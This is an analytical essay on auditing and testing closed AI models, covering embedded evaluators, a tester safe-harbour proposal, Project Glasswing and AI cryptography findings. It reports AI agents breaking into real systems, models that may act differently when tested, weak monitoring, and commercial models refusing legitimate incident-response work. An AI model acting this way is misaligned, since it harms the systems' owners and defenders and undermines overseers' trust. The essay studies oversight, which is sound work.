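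Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the fault OpenAI missed in GPT-4o. An auditor might want to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. The auditor can only compare answers with an ordinary account, but with access to the weights can train a program to look for the user's politics in the model's internal activity. If the program can't find the user's politics there, the model is probably not acting on them. Finding them is less informative, because a model may register a user's politics without changing its answer.

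*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should include black-box tests at a minimum. They provide evidence about the actual system, work on any type of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. They also show how the model would behave in practice, though less reliably if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, or if the developer knows the test questions and adjusts the model to pass them. Black-box tests are a good way to prove that a flaw exists, so they suit bug hunters better than auditors who have to vouch for a system's safety.

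Company records are particularly useful for checking repairs. An auditor who has the old and new versions of a model and the examples the developer used to train the new one can look for attacks the repair missed. A user of the service usually has only the new version.

### Inspectors inside the company

An auditor with deeper access might leak the model's weights, but Casper and colleagues argue that auditors don't need a copy. They could run their analyses on the developer's servers through a special interface, or work in a secure room on its premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and laws already bind financial auditors to confidentiality. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

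Some developers have since allowed much more access. In a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, received internal models, unedited records of the models' reasoning and other private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and office space. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, but it can remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of its models' design. METR may say whether it considers a removal justified.

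METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers therefore can't check much of the evidence that mattered most to METR's judgement and have to trust METR on it.

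METR's access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, which added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The private central estimate was just under two, so the public statement was defensible but sounded more certain than the company was.

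Another METR review dealt with misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, before the new access terms applied. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to be very dangerous. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

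Someone who read only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to notice the mistake. But Anthropic gave the examples to reviewers who might criticise it. It had the right to veto or redact their review and did neither, and the reviewers say its feedback changed none of their conclusions.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company to restrain it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks such ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss those supervisors.

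METR can embarrass Anthropic, as its published criticism shows, but it can't order the company to fix anything. Irene Solaiman, now policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Six people inside a company may have plenty of expertise, but outsiders can't repeat a test that depends on confidential data.

### What discourages everyone else

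METR looks for flaws at Anthropic by invitation. Uninvited testers have to accept the terms of service, which in early 2024 generally banned the methods they most needed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms for popular systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others banned jailbreaks and similar ways around safeguards. Companies could close a tester's account without giving a reason or allowing an appeal.

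Longpre and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts that people were using for research in the public interest. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check these cases. In one case they do describe, Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had helped to show that the system had a "visual plagiarism problem". The suspensions cost the artist hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and bans on payment cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

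Testers also risk lawsuits. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use their computer systems in unauthorised ways. Another law forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted material. The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. It is unclear how either law applies to jailbreaks, and this uncertainty may deter researchers such as doctoral students.

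In 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had bug bounties and some legal protection for testers, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. They usually didn't cover getting a model to produce hate speech or instructions for a crime. Bounties have since become broader. Anthropic, for example, has offered rewards for jailbreaks that produce answers about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A programme like that still offers nothing to someone who finds that a model gives reckless advice to users who are upset.

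Longpre and colleagues also draw on informal conversations with people in the field to describe how such obstacles affect research. Some researchers choose less sensitive subjects than they otherwise would. Others share a serious flaw only with close contacts because they don't know whether they may publish it. People without connections at a company may hear nothing back when they apply for research access. These conversations leave out anyone who gave up or never started, so they could easily understate the problem. They also come from people who were campaigning for change.

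Reporting becomes even harder when a flaw affects several models. A tester whose jailbreak works on five closed models has to approach five companies, which may have different rules and may not all reply. If one company fixes the flaw and then publishes the details, it exposes users of the other four. In ordinary software, a coordinator such as CERT can pass the report to everyone who needs it. Carlini and his co-authors notified several AI companies of their attack themselves, but their team included employees of two leading developers.

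### A safe harbour for testers

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises to people who test their systems in good faith. Under the legal promise, developers would not sue testers. Under the technical one, they would make reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts and to restore any suspended by mistake. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or taking their data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

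Whether a tester acted in good faith would depend on what they did, and the company could not be the only judge. In 2024 Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this, so a tester could follow every published rule and still have no firm protection.

The technical promise is harder to keep because a developer has to decide about an account before it knows what the user will do with the answers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, give them traceable API keys and take responsibility for any misuse through those keys. Alternatively, the developer could keep its usual monitoring and offer an independent appeal after a suspension.

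Longpre and colleagues argue that such protection would not help misusers, because anyone who broke the law or the testing rules would lose it. The argument works for legal protection, since a court can examine the facts afterwards, but it works less well for an account that can produce dangerous information. If a misuser posing as a researcher gets a working recipe for a toxin, they still have it after the protection is withdrawn. Thieves already search for ordinary API keys, and keys with fewer restrictions would be worth more to them. These are good reasons to require advance approval for work on biological weapons, but weak reasons to require it for testing a chatbot for plagiarism or political bias.

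OpenAI adopted part of the proposal before Longpre and colleagues published it. After reading an early draft, the company extended its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and academic work on model safety, though the limits of that protection remained somewhat unclear. The most visible changes since then have benefited chosen evaluators such as METR more than independent testers. In 2026, two years after the proposal, Foerster complained that academics struggle to get access for research on attacks.

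If closing a system drives away many people who would have tested it, giving access to a few evaluators is a poor substitute. A small team can study a model in depth, but it will not think of everything that thousands of users might try, so the lost testing can outweigh the advantage of secrecy.

### Why a developer might leave a flaw alone

Suppose a developer knows of a flaw and considers only its own interests. Let F be the cost of repairing it, H the harm it does to other people, and *s* the share of that harm the developer will have to pay for. Let *q* be the chance that outsiders expose the flaw, and L what the exposure would cost the company in lost trust and business. The developer will repair the flaw if

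F < *s*H + *q*L.

If a flaw does $10 million of harm, the developer pays for 5% of it, and there is a 10% chance of an exposure that would cost the developer $5 million, then leaving the flaw alone costs the developer $1 million on average. It would not pay $2 million for a repair, even though the repair would prevent $10 million of harm. If more testing raised the chance of exposure to 40%, leaving the flaw alone would cost the developer $2.5 million on average, so the repair would be worthwhile. But the developer could also lower the chance of exposure by discouraging testers, which may be much cheaper than repairing anything.

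Software vendors have often acted as if they had little reason to fix flaws that weren't public. Many ignored the private reports they received through CERT, and Citibank went to court to keep flaws secret. Arora and colleagues found that vendors patched much faster once a flaw was public. AI developers may have even less reason to act on jailbreaks, because most of the harm falls on people who are not their customers, and stricter filters annoy their customers.

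The formula assumes the developer knows about the flaw, which is not always true. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's second risk report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had not noticed earlier. The company had to revise its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

Preparing for an outside review can reveal flaws before the reviewers start work. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems, and disclosed three. In August, while collecting records to give to METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the fourth incident, which they found in that set. The company then extended its search to about 481 million records and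 found no other case as serious.

### What pushes developers to act

Anthropic disclosed the filter gap and the four incidents itself, which a company hiding its flaws would not do. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits it with revealing other alarming facts it could have kept quiet, provided it did not leave out the worst. One of those it revealed was that it had run AI agents without monitoring while they had access to sensitive resources. A company that promotes itself as safe may gain more trust than it loses by admitting a mistake, especially if it expects the mistake to come out anyway.

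Concern for reputation can also lead a company to play down a flaw. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the campaigner Nathan Calvin complained about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. In the letter, the company described the break-ins as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but it later backed away from this. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better, and said something would be wrong if companies of its size did not face harsh criticism almost daily.

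Lawsuits make developers pay for more of the harm, which raises *s* in the formula, but plaintiffs first need evidence. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. So the threat of liability gives a company reason both to repair its model and to object to how people investigate it. Investors may add some pressure. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public by late October 2026, and shareholders in the US can sue over misleading statements about serious risks.

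Customers push hardest for developers to fix flaws that hurt them, such as one that lets a stranger hijack their AI agent. They have less reason to care if someone misuses the same model against a third party, so regulators matter more for flaws that allow such misuse.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators get much of their information from a company's employees. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", while the researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

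Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him further details. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the three had done wrong.

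Without that information, outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company has a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and even a well-meaning employee can give an evaluator something that should have stayed private. But the researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. This could happen even if the company's account is accurate, because employees who don't know what they are allowed to share may say as little as possible. METR had already published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in August, so OpenAI had not kept the incident secret, but the dismissals may matter more for future investigations.

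### Auditors by the end of the year

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with the US government. On December 3 they agreed on the first deadlines. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models by December 31, and hire an outside auditor to do the same. The accord carries no penalty for missing the date.

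Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that AI companies have until January to agree on standards for their internal controls, so an auditor hired in December will start without agreed standards to check those controls against. The companies also choose their own auditors. Anderson noticed that evaluators who worked for a vendor often found far less than hostile outsiders did, and an AI auditor who wants another contract would be under similar pressure to find less.

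Financial audits have some of the same problems, but US law requires auditors of listed companies to follow common standards and avoid conflicts of interest. The AI accord could still be useful if it gives auditors enough access and lets them publish what they find. An auditor who reports privately to management might help a company fix flaws but would tell the public very little.

Government testers don't depend on developers for income, but they may face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, have begun reporting informally to a White House office. The agency belongs to the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent. A White House that wants to help American companies, or punish one of them, could try to influence the agency's findings. No public evidence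 shows that this has happened. But people know some verdicts only through the developer, such as CAISI's on the repaired Fable 5, and these are harder to trust if both the developer and the government might want good news.

### Many eyes on open weights

Supporters of open-weight models say that publishing the weights solves most of these problems, since nobody needs permission to test a model they have downloaded. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that independent safety research was concentrated on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models. Researchers liked Llama partly because they could attack it on their own computers without losing an account. Developers also can't change or withdraw a downloaded model in the middle of an experiment, as they can a closed one.

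The leading open-weight models attract serious examination. Within about two months of GLM-5.3's release, CAISI, the Japanese AI safety institute, Irregular, Epoch AI and Anthropic had all published tests of it. Z.ai could not have stopped any of them, including Anthropic, its competitor. But these organisations are well funded, and they were interested in GLM-5.3 because it was unusually good at hacking. A less capable model may get hardly any attention even if many businesses rely on it, as happened with OpenSSL before Heartbleed.

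Some discoveries made on open-weight models also apply to closed ones. For example, gibberish attacks developed on open-weight models transferred to GPT-4 and Claude 2. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues needed the weights to find out how easily someone can remove a model's refusals. Their finding gives any developer reason not to rely on refusal training alone, but attackers read this research too.

Testers can learn little from a model's weights about where a fault came from. Casper and colleagues describe how researchers who inspected widely used public training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that earlier checks had missed. Most developers of leading models, open or closed, do not publish their training data. Without it, testers struggle to tell whether someone planted harmful examples, whether the developer used copyrighted work, or whether a model solved a test problem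 or remembered the answer. Irregular partly got around this last problem with GLM-5.3 by altering programs the model had probably seen, but it had to infer from the model's behaviour what it remembered.

Open weights do not remove every legal obstacle. Llama 2's licence ended a user's right to use the model if they used its answers in a lawsuit over intellectual property. Anyone who wanted to show in court that Llama 2 copied protected work therefore risked losing permission to use the model.

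Developers can share their weights and their records separately. One company could keep its weights private but let auditors inspect its training data, failed tests and earlier versions, while another publishes its weights and keeps the rest private. The first company's auditors might find the cause of a flaw, while thousands of people with the second company's weights could only observe a similar one. But the auditors would need permission to inspect the material and to disclose what they found.

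## Reserving the strongest flaw-finding AI for chosen defenders

Until 2026, the debate about closed AI was mostly about flaws in the AI systems themselves. Then models became good at finding flaws in ordinary software, so a developer that keeps such a model closed now also decides who may use it to search browsers, banking systems and hospital networks for weaknesses. Everyone else has to defend their own software with weaker tools.

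In April 2026, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to let selected defenders use its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, first, instead of selling it to everyone. The model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

### Who got access

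Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was committing up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations could join if they met the company's conditions.

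All eleven launch partners are American, and most are very large. Starting with such companies makes sense because a repair to Windows or Chrome protects an enormous number of people. Open-source projects could also benefit without using the model, because Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them itself. But it could not scan a company's private code without the company's help. Exclusion therefore does the most harm to organisations that write their own software.

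Defenders sometimes needed the government's approval as well as Anthropic's. The export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June also applied to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, so defenders lost access to it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored access for "a set of US organizations" after the government agreed.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is more open in principle. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But applicants still have to prove who they are, and OpenAI decides whom to trust. Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* describes two tiers for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for security work. Daybreak Red offers specialised models for riskier research. One of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber,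 can help build a working attack, which general-purpose models often refuse to do.

OpenAI also lets security companies build its models into their own products, according to ITPro, so a hospital might benefit by buying one of those products instead of applying for access. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first reserve the model's strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers.

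### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By June 2, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, by Anthropic's count. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published in November, reported that the security company VulnCheck had counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

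These counts describe different software. Partners found the 10,000 flaws in their own code, and a company that repairs its own product need not tell the public how it found the flaw. The ledger covers flaws that Anthropic found itself, mainly in open-source projects. So the counts don't show that Glasswing's partners fixed only 217 of the 10,000 flaws.

The counts also cover different stages of review and reporting. Anthropic's dashboard has listed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Anthropic had reported 1,862 findings to maintainers after review and sent another 3,225 directly, with a warning that these might include false alarms. That total of 5,087 is close to VulnCheck's count of 5,083, so the figures probably date from about the same time.

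Nobody had yet checked most of the candidate flaws. In May, a post on Openwall (2026) had quoted Anthropic's explanation that human review was "the rate limiting step". Even after a review, a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to understand the flaw, write a patch and make sure it breaks nothing else.

The table combines Anthropic's May figures with VulnCheck's two counts. The number of reports includes the flaws that maintainers went on to fix.

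| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Marked as fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6.1% |
| About five months into Glasswing | 2,298 | 202 | 8.8% |
| November | 5,083 | 217 | 4.3% |

Between the last two rows, the number of reports more than doubled, but the number marked as fixed rose by only 15. VulnCheck gave an even lower share in its earlier count, 0.8%, because it divided the 202 fixes by all 26,153 findings at the time. That share is a fair measure of the whole effort's progress but a poor measure of how maintainers responded, since they had not yet heard about most of those flaws.

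The true number of fixes could be higher, since maintainers sometimes ship a repair without announcing it. It could be lower, since VulnCheck found patches that came out before Anthropic had reported the flaw. In one case, a company called AISLE had already found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix. The number of reports is also uncertain. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that some totals fell in November because many reported findings were duplicates.

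An early search by VulnCheck found 40 public vulnerability records that credited Anthropic's researchers, only one of which named Glasswing. This is weaker evidence, because finders often go uncredited and partners don't have to mention the programme.

VulnCheck could make these criticisms because Anthropic publishes a ledger. Until a project has fixed a flaw, the ledger omits the project's name and the type of flaw and gives a hash instead, a short code calculated from the details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the company has not changed them. Outsiders can therefore follow the programme's progress without getting a list of unrepaired flaws.

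Large partners seem to have done much better at fixing flaws than open-source projects. Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft expected its batches of patches to keep growing. These companies employ people to write patches and can send the patches straight to customers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) concluded in June that AI was finding flaws in open-source software faster than projects could repair them.

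### How much the head start was worth

A head start helps only with flaws that someone fixes before attackers catch up. About five months after Glasswing began, anyone could download GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability was close to that of Mythos Preview. Around the same time, by VulnCheck's count, more than nine tenths of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had no recorded fix. Unless a great many fixes went unrecorded, five months was too short for most of those flaws.

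It is also unclear how many of the discoveries required Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Defenders may have been able to find many of the same flaws with models already on sale.

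This would weaken Anthropic's claims for Glasswing but strengthen the case for restricting the model. An attacker needs to turn a flaw into a working attack, while a defender can usually fix the flaw without one. A working attack can help defenders show that a flaw is serious and decide what to fix first. But if Mythos Preview's main advantage was in exploiting flaws, keeping it from the public hindered attackers more than defenders.

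In late August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several signatories sell the defences they recommended, but the pace of repairs in the ledger gives some independent reason for concern.

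More people looking for flaws would do little for a project that already has hundreds of unread reports. OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits have started Patch the Planet, an initiative to help open-source projects turn findings into fixes. That help addresses the backlog more directly than another scan would. More than 30 projects had signed up when ITPro described the initiative, including Python and the widely used download tool cURL.

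### Refused in the middle of an attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, commercial models refused to help with much of the investigation. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they refused because staff had to submit large amounts of real attack code and commands, and the providers' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

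Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers, which also meant that the attackers' data, and the passwords and keys in it, did not have to leave the company. Sherman (2026) observes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American company had used a Chinese model to respond to an attack by American models. OpenAI had been running its own models with their safeguards off. Willison (2026) called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

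The case gives less support for releasing the most capable models. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models at hacking, yet it was good enough for the investigation. Hugging Face needed a model without the restrictions, and either a trusted account with looser safeguards or a downloaded model could have met that need. Its business also depends on open-weight models, which gave it a reason to publicise this advantage, but the refusals still happened.

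A trusted account helps in an emergency only if the company already has one, because checking an applicant properly takes time and a company under attack may have only hours. Hugging Face advised others to plan for this. One way is to keep a capable open-weight model ready, which the company can still use if a provider suspends its account or a government withdraws the closed model.

Access for defenders widened in the following weeks. On August 10, OpenAI announced in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that more security companies would be able to offer its models to the organisations they protect. OpenAI called this a response to a growing gap in defences, and it is unclear whether the break-in prompted it. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that in September the company committed $1 billion to subsidised access,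 training and technical support over about six months, with priority for defenders with few resources. Much of the $1 billion is access to OpenAI's own products, so the commitment probably costs the company less than that and may win it customers.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

When ordinary software has a flaw, its maker can repair it. Encryption, however, depends on mathematical problems that a computer can create easily but cannot solve in any practical amount of time. If somebody finds a faster way to solve one of these problems, every product that relies on it becomes weaker at once. All of those products then have to switch to another encryption method, which can take years.

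Anthropic had published some findings of this kind. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a shortened version of AES, the most common cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought it was an ideal time to find weaknesses in post-quantum cryptography (methods designed to withstand future quantum computers) because the world was already moving to it.

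On November 30, Anthropic published more research, this time on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new methods. Outside cryptographers found it interesting but no threat to encryption in use, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026).

The dispute in December concerned other discoveries, which remain secret. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". One of them was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect the government's own secrets. It urged operators of classified systems to switch to post-quantum methods faster.

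The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), any further work was to go to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI replied with a joint statement. Each company's researchers had been testing unreleased models when they discovered, independently of the other company, that some cryptographic methods in use online were weaker than people had thought. According to the statement, the US government's post-quantum standards were unaffected and the public faced no immediate threat. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also planned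 to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

The statement did not mention a pause, and other accounts conflict. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the government had asked for one but that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their work. On December 8, the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The agency may also want lasting rules. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* lists security clearances for sensitive research and limits on what commercial users could do with AI models. Constantin adds that the agency might see findings first.

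### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, made the best-known case against a slowdown. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports telling the authorities about a discovery and allowing time for repairs before publishing it, but opposes slowing down discovery itself. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If American researchers stop, she argues, adversaries can still find the same weaknesses. Goldwasser also has a commercial interest, because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

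Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within a few months, which supports her argument because a third laboratory could plausibly do the same. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts also think research controls would harm national security. Constantin's headline quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

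One reason to slow down is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken today's encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials fear that China might steal the work and finish it. A pause would leave less to steal. Once the government knows enough to tell everyone to replace an old encryption method, a more efficient attack on it adds little to the warning but would be very useful to a thief.

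That reasoning does not apply to the replacement methods. If they have a serious weakness, it is far better to learn of it before the whole internet depends on them. A limit on refining attacks against old encryption is therefore easier to defend than a pause on all cryptography research, which would also stop researchers from testing the replacements.

Secrecy has already caused problems. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how the lack of detail led to rumours that banks and large parts of the internet were only days or weeks from being vulnerable. Soghoian fears that panic will push organisations to change their encryption in a rush, which would cost more than a planned change and could take down important systems.

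The silence didn't fully protect the secret either. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, looked at which methods the NSA told operators to stop using. Soghoian reports that Valsorda inferred a possible attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of methods, that would need only ordinary computers. He may be wrong, but attackers can make the same inference, because advice to abandon a method points to its weakness, much as a software patch shows where a flaw was.

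### Who should choose the defenders

The developer is the obvious candidate to decide who gets a tool that could do serious harm in the wrong hands, because it knows the model best, sees how customers use it and can cut them off. But it also has customers to win and competitors to beat, which could influence its choices. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security services, and their smaller rivals outside the programme had to compete without Mythos Preview. Amazon and Google, also launch partners, are major investors in Anthropic. These companies also run some of the world's most important software, so a neutral selector might well have chosen them too. Published criteria and an independent appeal, like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed for suspended testers, would make favouritism easier to detect.

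Wider access reduces favouritism but makes leaks more likely. Suppose each organisation has a one in 1,000 chance each month of letting a criminal use its account. With 50 organisations, the chance that at least one does so in a given month is about 5%. With 200, roughly the size of Glasswing after its expansion, it is about 18%. A developer can close a stolen account, so this kind of leak can be brief. A stolen list of unrepaired flaws is worse, because the thief can use it until every project on it has finished its repairs. Slow repairs therefore make such a list more dangerous to hold.

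A government agency would have less commercial interest in the choice. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with enough skilled staff to test the leading models. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it can benefit from a flaw that stays secret. The AI companies say the weaknesses they found have always existed, and Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of them, which nobody outside the agency can answer. A right to see findings first would give the NSA more chances to exploit a weakness before defenders hear of it. Soghoian would rather have NIST, which sets the civilian encryption standards, speak for the government, and would let cryptographers receive briefings and discuss them publicly.

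The government already helps decide who gets the strongest models, as it did when it approved users of Mythos 5. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without telling the public, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He broadly approves of how the government and the companies have cooperated. But a company that loses access through a secret decision cannot easily challenge it, and researchers cannot study whether such decisions made anyone safer.

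An international body might be fairer to defenders outside the United States, but none has the staff or authority to decide who gets access, and China would be unlikely to let one choose the users of its models. Z.ai picked its own security partners before it released GLM-5.3. For now, companies and governments in both countries will probably keep choosing defenders themselves. Excluded organisations can still use available open-weight models, as Hugging Face did, but attackers can use them too.
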